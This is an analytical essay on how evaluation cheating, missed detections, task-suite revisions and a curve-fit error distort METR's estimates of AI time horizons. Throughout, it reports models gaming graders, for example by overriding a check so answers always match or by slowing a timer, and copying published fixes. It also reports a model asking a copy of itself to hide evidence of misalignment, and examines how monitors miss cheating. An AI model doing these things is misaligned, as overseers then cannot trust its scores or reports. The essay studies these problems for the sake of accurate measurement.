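The calculation is only an illustration. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's figures come from the March 2025 suite, while GPT-5.6 Sol's come from the January 2026 suite, known as TH1.1. METR (2026) also changed its evaluation software when it introduced TH1.1, and the new suite shifted METR's estimates for older models somewhat. The November 2025 figures predate a correction that METR made to its curve fit in March 2026. The lenient figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is a minimum and falls outside the suite's reliable range, so the 36-day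 result is an upper limit and is itself unreliable.

Even the strict doubling time of 107 days is uncertain. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max held at 2 hours 45 minutes, the ends of GPT-5.6 Sol's strict interval give doubling times of 254 and 57 days. Using the same rule for both models can also give the wrong growth rate. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have solved all its cheated tasks honestly and GPT-5.6 Sol none of its own, the fair comparison would be 3.8 hours with 11.3 hours, a doubling time of 139 days. In the opposite case, the doubling time would be 33 days or less. The strict figure lies between these two, so strict scoring doesn't give the slowest growth consistent with the data.

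### Ability, tendency to cheat and the wording of tasks

The ratio rose at least 17-fold, from 1.4 to at least 24, but in the invented suite this requires the share of cheating runs to rise only about fivefold, from 4% to 20%. The rest of the increase comes from the limits of the suite. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, few failures remain to limit its estimated horizon, so each extra pass raises the horizon by a larger factor. A more capable model can therefore have a larger ratio even if it cheats no more often than its predecessor.

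Ability also matters because a model needs some technical skill to find and use a loophole. A weak model may try to cheat as often as a strong one but fail, so its lenient and strict scores are identical.

Models of similar ability differ widely in how often they cheat. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, measures this with a benchmark called CheatBench. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% or more for models in the Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek families.

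Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found a similar spread across 25 scenarios, with cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in the same comparison, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate was 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests and 11% on CheatBench, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model, and neither result can simply be applied to METR's tasks.

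GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been unusually prone to breaking rules. Transformer reports that OpenAI tested the model by replaying real tasks from its own employees. In about one in 400 coding tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, far more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI attributed this to overeagerness to finish the task and an overly permissive reading of instructions. The tests covered ordinary work, not benchmarks, but both explanations could also account for the model's cheating on METR's tasks.

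A more capable model can cheat less than its predecessor. After its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none. The result comes from the developer's own test, and exceeding an authorised scope is not the same as cheating on a score. But together with Gray Swan's low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, it suggests that the gap between lenient and strict scores need not keep widening as models improve.

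A fall in cheating can also distort the strict trend. Suppose two successive models could both reach a horizon of 20 hours without cheating. The older one cheats so often that its strict horizon is 11.3 hours, while the newer one never cheats and scores the full 20. Strict scoring would show 0.8 doublings of progress, about 100 days' worth at a doubling time of 120 days, although the two models are equally capable. A forecaster who sees a sudden rise after a model like GPT-5.6 Sol would need to know how much of it came from less cheating.

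METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect cheating rates, which further complicates the comparison. Wording also affects what counts as cheating, since METR's definition includes strategies that the task disallows. If the instructions don't clearly rule out a shortcut, a model that takes it may have misread the task, or the task may have been unclear. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that instructions as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour.

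An evaluator could replace the assumptions about q with evidence by closing the loophole, or adding a clear instruction not to use it, and then repeating the tasks on which the model cheated. The honest success rate in the repeat runs would estimate q directly, though a changed instruction might also alter how the model approaches the work. Older models would need the same repeat runs to keep the trend comparable, and that isn't always possible. When METR introduced TH1.1, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that already had them, partly because some models were no longer publicly available.

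Heavy cheating can also keep a model out of the trend. METR publishes a horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it considers reliable, and as of September 2026 its tracker had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving out unreliable numbers is reasonable, but if METR leaves out the models that cheat most, the trend line describes only the models that are easier to measure.

METR has since extended its tests in a November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. With more long tasks, a time horizon estimate should depend less on a handful of runs.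 Human judging also leaves no automated grader to exploit, although an agent could still try to mislead the judges.

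## How much undetected cheating would change the trend

Strict scoring removes only the cheating that evaluators find. A successful cheating run that METR's checks miss still counts as a success and raises the model's time horizon. If newer models cheat undetected more often than older ones, progress looks faster than it is.

### How METR finds cheating runs

METR looks for suspicious runs mainly with a monitor, a language model that reads the record of a run in pieces and gives a reason and a score from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating). METR has also looked for implausibly high scores and searched its records for words such as "hack", "exploit" and "cheating". Human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and rescore confirmed cases of cheating as failures.

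For a June 2025 report on six DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR reviewed the runs that its monitor scored 8 or higher. It found between 2 and 15 cheating attempts per model in 1,048 runs, and none of the attempts earned full marks. The number of attempts rose from 2 to 15 between the older and newer versions of DeepSeek-R1, but fell from 10 to 6 between the older and newer versions of DeepSeek-V3.

Cheating rates also depend on the task. In another June 2025 report, METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, the suite's main set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research problems, or at least 30% of runs. This is possibly because o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, but those tasks were also harder and used a different scaffold. In one run, o3 replaced the operation that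 compared its answer with the correct one, so that the two always matched. When METR asked o3 ten times whether another of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

### How many cases the checks miss

A monitor's recall is the share of cheating runs that it catches. In October 2025, METR (2025) released 10,919 labelled runs for testing monitors, including 103 in which a model had cheated without being prompted to. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the best monitor had a recall of 87%. A month later, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a monitor that had caught 95% of known cases of cheating by other models at a similar setting. Reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of the 27 runs it flagged, so about half of the flags were false alarms.

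In the o3 report, METR also compared two detection methods, a monitor and a check for unusually high scores, on the same RE-Bench runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cheating runs. Only the monitor found another two, and only the score check found one more.

The monitor found four cases of cheating and the score check found three, with two in common. Ecologists use the same kind of overlap between two rounds of trapping to estimate the size of an animal population. Their method gives an estimated total of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than METR found, which would put the monitor's recall at 4 out of 6, or 67%. The estimate rests on very few cases and assumes that the two methods miss cases independently. If both miss the same subtle cases, the true total is higher. METR called this early monitor crude and warned that its counts could be significant underestimates.

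A monitor's recall on known cases is weak evidence of how well it detects new kinds of cheating, because METR found the known cases through odd scores, keyword searches and automated flags, followed by human review. METR would have missed a cheating run with a plausible score, none of the keywords and no flag, so a monitor could miss every run like it and still have a measured recall of 95%.

Monitors also miss obvious cases. In one run, an agent made the grader's clock run 1,000 times too slowly, so that its program would appear 1,000 times faster. A monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and described the agent's changes as valid improvements.

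Labels from outside auditors make a better test because they don't depend on the detector's methods. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) used auditors' published rulings on 90 runs, and its detector flagged 10 of the 11 in which the auditors had found cheating. In the eleventh, the record that the detector read didn't include the script that prepared the training data, so a better detector reading the same record would also have missed that evidence.

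### From recall to missed runs

If N runs cheat successfully and the checks catch a fraction r of them, the number detected is d = r·N. The total is therefore N = d / r, and the number missed is

N − d = d(1 − r) / r

METR confirmed 14 cheating runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At a recall of 95%, it would have missed about one more (14 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.7). At a recall of 50%, it would have missed another 14.

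A monitor's overall recall can be much lower than its recall on familiar tricks. Suppose half of the successful cheating runs use familiar tricks and half use new ones, and the monitor catches 95% of the first group and 10% of the second. Overall recall is then 52.5%, so 14 detected runs imply about 13 missed ones.

### How much inflation the speed-up would require

METR's January 2026 estimates give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Could undetected cheating account for the difference? Over T days, a trend line with doubling time D rises by T / D doublings. To make a true doubling time look like a shorter, apparent one, inflation has to grow by a factor of

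2^(T / D_apparent − T / D_true)

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and 560 days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In that time, an 89-day doubling time gives 6.29 doublings and a 196-day doubling time gives 2.86. The difference is 3.43 doublings, or a factor of about 10.8. Undetected inflation would therefore have had to grow about elevenfold to make a 196-day doubling time look like an 89-day one.

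If GPT-4o's score was correct, Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon would have been about 27 minutes, not the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR published. That would make it less capable than OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes a year earlier.

The table shows the effect of less extreme leaks. It uses the invented six-length suite from the discussion of cheating runs, with 385 runs and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's strict horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes. The last column assumes that missed cheating inflated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the same factor but did not inflate GPT-4o's.

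| Recall | Missed runs for 14 found | Horizon with missed runs counted as failures | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7 | 2h42m | 89 days |
| 87% | 2 | 2h37m | 90 days |
| 50% | 14 | 2h00m | 96 days |
| 25% | 42 | 1h05m | 113 days |

The corrected doubling time reaches 196 days only if recall is below 12%, meaning that METR found 14 cheating runs and missed more than 100. METR's October 2025 collection suggests that far fewer were missed. METR presumed 8,229 runs in that collection were honest without reviewing them, and it estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. Even if every mislabeled run were a successful cheating run, the same error rate would mean 23 missed runs out of 385 and a corrected doubling time of about 101 days.

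The elevenfold figure depends on the slope of a line fitted to many models. Comparing only the two end points reduces how much inflation would have to grow. On the March 2025 suite, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes, so Claude Opus 4.5's was 31.5 times as long, which is one doubling every 112 days. If the true doubling time were 196 days, inflation would have to grow 4.3-fold to produce that result. In the invented suite, this would still require about 66 missed runs and a recall of about 18%.

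Small amounts of undetected cheating could explain part of the acceleration up to late 2025, but not all of it. If inflation from cheating tripled, a true doubling time of 120 days would look like 89 days.

### Models released since then

The same reasoning is much less reassuring about 2026 models, because METR (2026) found much more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol. In the invented suite, that model's cheating share of about 20% would be 77 of 385 runs. If those 77 are the runs METR detected, a recall of 95% means it missed another four. A recall of 50% means it missed another 77, and the horizon would fall from 11.3 hours to just under two hours.

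The 219 days between METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol are also a shorter period. Over that time, inflation would have to grow only 1.9-fold to make a true doubling time of 196 days look like the strict figure of 107 days. In the invented suite, missing 26 of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs would be enough, which corresponds to a recall of 75%. METR's measured recall is higher, but only on familiar kinds of cheating.

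Several studies have compared undeserved scores in older and newer models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to re-read 3,810 passing runs in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They counted cheating as confirmed only when the record showed that the model deliberately used a specific trick and that the trick was linked to the grade. The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, which, like SWE-bench Verified, uses software problems that developers have already fixed. The table gives the share of passed tasks with at least one confirmed cheating run.

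| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Most of the fall in cheating came from agents no longer copying the official fix from the project's stored history. Luo and colleagues don't attribute this to better behaviour, because access to that history and to the internet may have differed between models. The latest models also passed fewer of the tasks on which their predecessors had cheated, but this explains little of the drop, since the cheating rate still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both Anthropic models passed.

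Cheating inflates a score only on tasks that the agent would have failed without cheating. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports tests by Cursor, a coding-tool company. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55 of every 100 tasks. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a drop of only 14 points. If nothing else changed, the model solved about three-quarters of those 55 tasks honestly.

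The effect on measured progress was still large. On the related SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with the ordinary set-up and 6.0 points higher with the restrictions, with both models at their maximum settings. Jain found no such growth in inflation for GPT models. Inflation was 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.5, both at their highest setting in the comparison.

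These rates can't be applied directly to METR's suite, because they depend heavily on published fixes that an agent can look up. Other comparisons also disagree on whether newer models cheat more or less. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than current models, even when they found an opportunity. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that cheating fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, though it may only have moved to harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones.

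### Whether better models hide cheating better

A fall in detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. If they hide it better, the share of cheating that is detected falls as models improve, and strict scoring becomes less reliable even though there appears to be less cheating to correct. According to METR's o3 report, if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, training also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. OpenAI has found that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheat in subtler ways instead.

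Evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol partly supports the objection. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. METR says that a future model that visibly misbehaves far less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection.

A benchmark trick usually has to appear in the agent's code or commands, where a monitor can see it. In METR's October 2025 tests, hiding an agent's written reasoning made little difference to how well the monitor detected cheating, although few suitable runs were available. The models METR has caught cheating were also fairly open about it. o3 described its tricks in its code comments, and METR takes GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI would also have noticed more serious problems.

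Hidden tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on transcripts. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. If stronger models took just as many shortcuts but concealed them better, their scores should still drop on the hidden tests. The drop was smaller for stronger models, though it never disappeared.

A low cheating rate on one benchmark is hard to interpret, as GPT-6 Astra's results show. Its rate was 0% on SWE-bench Pro and in CheatBench's software engineering category, which also tests whether agents look for an existing fix. But Phan and colleagues found that it tried to cheat in 90% of mathematical research runs, and its average across all ten categories was 47%. The model seems to have stopped looking up software fixes while continuing to cheat on other kinds of tasks.

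## Replacing faulty tasks can make progress look faster

Besides rescoring cheating runs, an evaluator can repair or remove faulty tasks. METR did both in January 2026, when it replaced its first task suite, TH1, with TH1.1. Many of the repairs fixed tasks that had given wrong results, yet the corrected data showed faster progress, with the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131.

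METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in TH1, changed 53 and added 73, for a new total of 228. It generally removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring contained errors. Of the 53 changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. The 73 additions all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. The 102 tasks that carried over unchanged make up less than half of the new suite.

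TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, which made the results for strong models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the model's estimated horizon. But 26 of the 31 long tasks have no measured human time, up from 8 of 14.

At the same time, METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

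### Lower scores for old models, higher scores for new ones

METR's comparison gives both estimates for seven models. These estimates date from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fit. The last column uses the earlier formula for a change in slope, which gives more weight to corrections for models released further from the average release date.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | In doublings | Share of the change in slope |
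|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | −0.63 | 33% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | −1.24 | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% | +0.10 | 1% |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | +0.36 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% | +0.23 | 3% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | +0.63 | 13% |
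| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | +0.15 | 4% |

The horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. A least-squares line through the seven TH1 horizons gives a doubling time of 174 days, compared with 138 days for the seven TH1.1 horizons. METR's own fits include other models, but the doubling time in those fits fell by a similar amount, from 165 to 131 days.

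About three-quarters of the apparent speed-up comes from lower scores for the two versions of GPT-4, which were already more than two years old. If only their scores had changed, the seven-model doubling time would have fallen from 174 to 146 days, whereas changing only the five newer models' scores would have reduced it to 163 days.

Those two scores are also among the least reliable. In TH1, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version's, while in TH1.1 the two are almost equal. Both scores are in or near the 2-to-30-minute range, where Fithian and Nguyen found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. When they refitted the data with a curve that allows for this, the horizons of six models, all between 2 and 15 minutes, changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. A fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may therefore reflect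 only a small difference in ability, but on the trend line it counts as much as the difference between 2 hours and 4 hours 43 minutes.

### Why the full series hardly moved

The effect of the revision depends on where the trend starts:

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Doublings a year, TH1 | Doublings a year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.9 | 1.9 |
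| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 3.4 | 4.1 |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster under TH1.1. The doubling time is about 21% shorter, so there are 26% more doublings a year.

The full series looks stable partly because METR didn't re-estimate the horizons of the oldest models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, so METR combined their TH1 horizons with the TH1.1 horizons of later models.

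These three models also reduce the effect of the corrections to the others. Adding the three, with their scores unchanged, to the seven models in the table moves the average release date from November 2024 to about August 2023. The two GPT-4 versions fall close to that average, one on either side, so the effects of their lower scores almost cancel out. The formula also divides by the sum of squared distances from the average date, which becomes more than eight times as large. The corrections that shortened the seven-model doubling time by 36 days would shorten a doubling time of 196 days by only about 6 days. In METR's own fit, which includes more models, the doubling time didn't get shorter.

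The unchanged 196 days is weak evidence that the long-run rate is correct, because METR never used the new tasks to test the three models that anchor the line. If TH1.1 had halved their horizons too, the ten-model calculation would give a doubling time of about 174 days.

A later start date avoids relying on old scores that METR can't check, but it leaves fewer models. TH1.1 has only 11 models that were the best available when they came out, and METR gives no confidence intervals for the doubling times since 2024. For the period since 2023, the new estimate of 131 days is just inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days. METR says this interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Since the two suites share 155 tasks, their results should agree more closely than the interval suggests.

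The start date affects the estimated rate of progress more than the revision does. In TH1, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 adds about 1.5 doublings a year, and switching to TH1.1 adds another 0.8. So two-thirds of the gap between the long-run and recent rates was present before METR changed any tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* nevertheless treats the revision as confirmation that progress had sped up.

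### Tasks or software

METR tested the effect of the new software by running some models on the same tasks in both systems. Three of them have results for both suites:

| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

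METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the software.

Between GPT-4o and o3, the table shows 3.35 doublings with the old tasks and software and 4.57 with the new ones, a difference of 1.22. Changing only the tasks raises the total to 4.27, so the tasks account for about three-quarters of the difference and the software for the rest. Changing the software first gives nearly the same split.

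This estimate is rough because METR rounded the horizons for the new suite to whole minutes and each horizon depends on a limited number of runs. Of the five models compared, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, so the software would probably matter less for other pairs of models.

METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew the model. Its horizon still fell by 35%, so Inspect can't have caused the drop.

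### Removals, changes and additions

The software comparison shows only the combined effect of removing 15 tasks, changing 53 and adding 73. METR had no rigid rule for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks their difficulty is probably distributed slightly differently. It still considers TH1.1 the better suite, though it accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

This explanation fits the pattern of results. If the added short tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, weak models' horizons fall. If the added long tasks are easier, or METR has overestimated how long they take people, strong models' horizons rise. Both changes could happen even if none of the old tasks were faulty.

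The effect of removing a task also depends on its fault. Removing a task that no agent can pass normally raises a model's horizon, because it takes away a failure. It therefore probably doesn't explain the lower GPT-4 scores, which account for most of the change in slope. Removing a task whose grader accepts wrong answers can lower a model's horizon, but only if the model was passing it. Removing a task that is easy to cheat on can raise a model's score if METR had been counting its cheating runs as failures.

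METR's public data would allow a direct test. METR fits each model's curve separately, so an analyst could delete the 15 removed tasks from the TH1 results and recalculate all 33 horizons without running any model again. The change in the trend line would be the effect of the removals. Refitting the curves in both datasets using only the 102 unchanged tasks would show the combined effect of the new software and random variation. The analyst could then add the changed tasks, and finally the new tasks. The effects may interact, so the analyst should repeat the calculation in a different order.

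Several people have reanalysed the data for other purposes. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) uses both releases to study whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. The releases share 155 tasks but only 1,707 runs, out of 41,629 in TH1 and 24,008 in TH1.1. Zhao doesn't recalculate the doubling times or isolate the effect of the removals, and Fithian and Nguyen analyse only the 228-task suite. Zhao's results for TH1.1 depend on whether METR measured or estimated a task's human time, so a test of the revision should also analyse measured and estimated tasks separately.

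### Excluding seven broken tasks

METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max isolates the effect of removing faulty tasks. METR reviewed many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model and found seven problematic tasks. Some were written for agents with tools that this one didn't have, and others had ambiguous instructions. Excluding all seven raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon to 28% above the original estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes.

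GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same percentage, so the correction added 0.36 doublings to both models' scores and left the growth between them unchanged. If it applied equally to every model, the trend would reach each milestone 32 days earlier with a doubling time of 89 days, or 70 days earlier with a doubling time of 196 days.

But GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out about three months apart and had similar horizons, so they reveal little about the effect on much weaker or stronger models. METR also calculated a horizon for a hypothetical composite agent that matches the best real agent on each task. Excluding the seven tasks raised its horizon from about 10 hours to 15 hours 35 minutes, an increase of 56%. The composite is biased upwards because it selects the luckiest agent on each task, and it may include cheating runs. Even so, the increase suggests that removing broken tasks raises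 the horizons of stronger agents more.

The success curve explains why. Suppose an invented suite has 16 tasks at each of six lengths (2, 8 and 30 minutes, and 2, 8 and 24 hours), and seven of the eight-hour tasks are impossible. With β at 0.86, as in the earlier examples, removing those seven tasks raises a stronger model's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes by 22%, but a weaker model's horizon of 3.5 minutes by only 1%. The curve predicts that the stronger model will pass 28% of eight-hour tasks and the weaker model 1.4%, so seven certain failures lower the stronger model's score noticeably but barely change the weaker model's.

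Over the 981 days between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this difference would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 158. This seven-day drop is about a fifth of the drop METR found for models since 2023. The 15 tasks METR removed in January could have had a larger or smaller effect, depending on their lengths and which models had passed them.

### What a review of failed runs misses

METR called its search for the seven tasks "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failed runs. Such a search brings impossible tasks up for review but misses tasks on which the grader accepts wrong work, because those runs are recorded as passes.

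Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks. Five of its failures are on impossible tasks, and five of its passes are on tasks with graders that accept wrong answers. On the 90 sound tasks, it passes 45, or 50%. A reviewer who checks only the failures removes the five impossible tasks and gets 50 passes out of 95, or 52.6%. The original score was right because the two kinds of fault cancelled out, so correcting only one kind made the score less accurate.

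Any rule that selects tasks by their results can cause a similar problem. In Zhao's simulations, dropping the tasks that every model or no model solved biased estimates of how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, while estimates from the full set were close to the true values. A fairer audit would check passes and failures at the same rate, or inspect every task without knowing which models had passed it.

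Removing tasks can also make progress look slower. In March 2026, METR recalculated its time horizon estimates without the 34 tasks it had made public, about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. But the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which flattens the trend line.

The drop came almost entirely from the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. A few tasks can therefore change the estimated trend even when they aren't faulty.

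### The November 2026 suite

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, states that the strongest models had already nearly saturated TH1.1, meaning that too few of its tasks were still difficult for them. METR's tracker still listed TH1.1 as the current suite in September, with a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that time horizons in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues double roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). According to the same report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week. Both figures are second-hand, and Faisal doesn't give the period that the doubling time covers.

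A doubling time of 110 days is longer than TH1.1's 89 days since 2024 and almost the same as TH1's 109. It could mean that progress has slowed or that task difficulty has changed again. Running the same older and newer models on both suites would help separate these explanations.

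## Errors in the curve fit near the limit of the tasks

A time horizon can be wrong even if every run and task is sound, because it comes from a curve fitted to the passes and failures. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in that fit. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, although no task or score had changed.

### A penalty that made the curves too shallow

The fit should choose the horizon h and steepness β that make the model's results most likely, which means maximising the log-likelihood

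L = Σ w · [S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the tasks. S is the model's actual success rate on a task, p is the rate the curve predicts, and w gives less weight to tasks from a large family of similar ones. Until March, METR's code instead maximised

10 · L − β²

Analysts often add a penalty such as β² to stop a fit from following noise, a technique called regularisation. The penalty pulls the slope β towards zero, so all of METR's curves were slightly too shallow. METR fixed this by raising a parameter from 10 to 100,000, which weakened the penalty so much that it no longer has a practical effect.

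The penalty doesn't apply to h, so the predicted number of passes at the fitted horizon still matches the actual number. But a shallower curve predicts more failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and more passes on longer ones. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, so the extra predicted failures outnumber the extra passes, and the fit raises h to compensate. The fit lowers h for a weak model, because most tasks are longer than its horizon.

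The table shows the effect in the invented six-length suite used earlier, assuming the penalty lowers β from 0.86 to 0.70 for every model.

| Correct 50% horizon | 50% horizon with penalty | Change | Correct 80% horizon | 80% horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 3.3 minutes | −19% | 48 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 0% | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 hours | 11.8 hours | +18% | 2 hours | 1h38m |

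METR found the same pattern in its own data. The penalty had lowered weak models' 50% horizons, raised strong models' 50% horizons and left those of models in between almost unchanged. It had also lowered nearly all models' 80% horizons, especially those of earlier models.

Since weak models are mostly old and strong models mostly new, this error makes the trend look steeper than it is. Going from 4 minutes to 10 hours takes 7.2 doublings, but the penalty makes it look like 7.8. If the measured doubling time over that range were 131 days, the true one would be 141 days.

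The doubling times that METR published in January (196, 131 and 89 days, depending on the start date) all include the penalty, and its March analysis of the mistake doesn't give corrected figures. Two models allow a rough estimate. According to a forum comment by tdko, the correction cut the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in January, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for April. The two models came out about 1,060 days apart, so the doubling time between them rises from 133 days to 141, or to 138 if GPT-4's increase is only rounding. Progress therefore looks roughly 4% to 6% slower, which is a small change compared with the gap between METR's 131-day and 89-day trends.

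Independent analyses also suggest that the choice of curve has a modest effect on the estimated rate of progress. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* refitted METR's data and got a doubling time of 121 days with the logistic curve and 130 days with isotonic regression, which requires only that success never rises as tasks get longer. The Bayesian model in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which estimates task difficulty and the trend together, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

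### Why the strongest model is the least certain

To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs tasks that it usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. Tasks that the strongest model usually fails are always scarce. No task in TH1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, which is only 1.3 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The suite extends more than 15 doublings below that horizon, to tasks that take about a second.

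The published confidence intervals widen near the limit of the tasks. In METR's January estimates, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.7 times the central estimate for o3, 2.2 times for GPT-5 and 2.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

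The estimate for the strongest model is the least certain, and it has one of the largest effects on the calculated rate of progress because that model is usually also one of the newest.

With so few failures on long tasks, the fit relies on the shape of the curve, which results on very short tasks help determine. METR demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed record was better than the real one.

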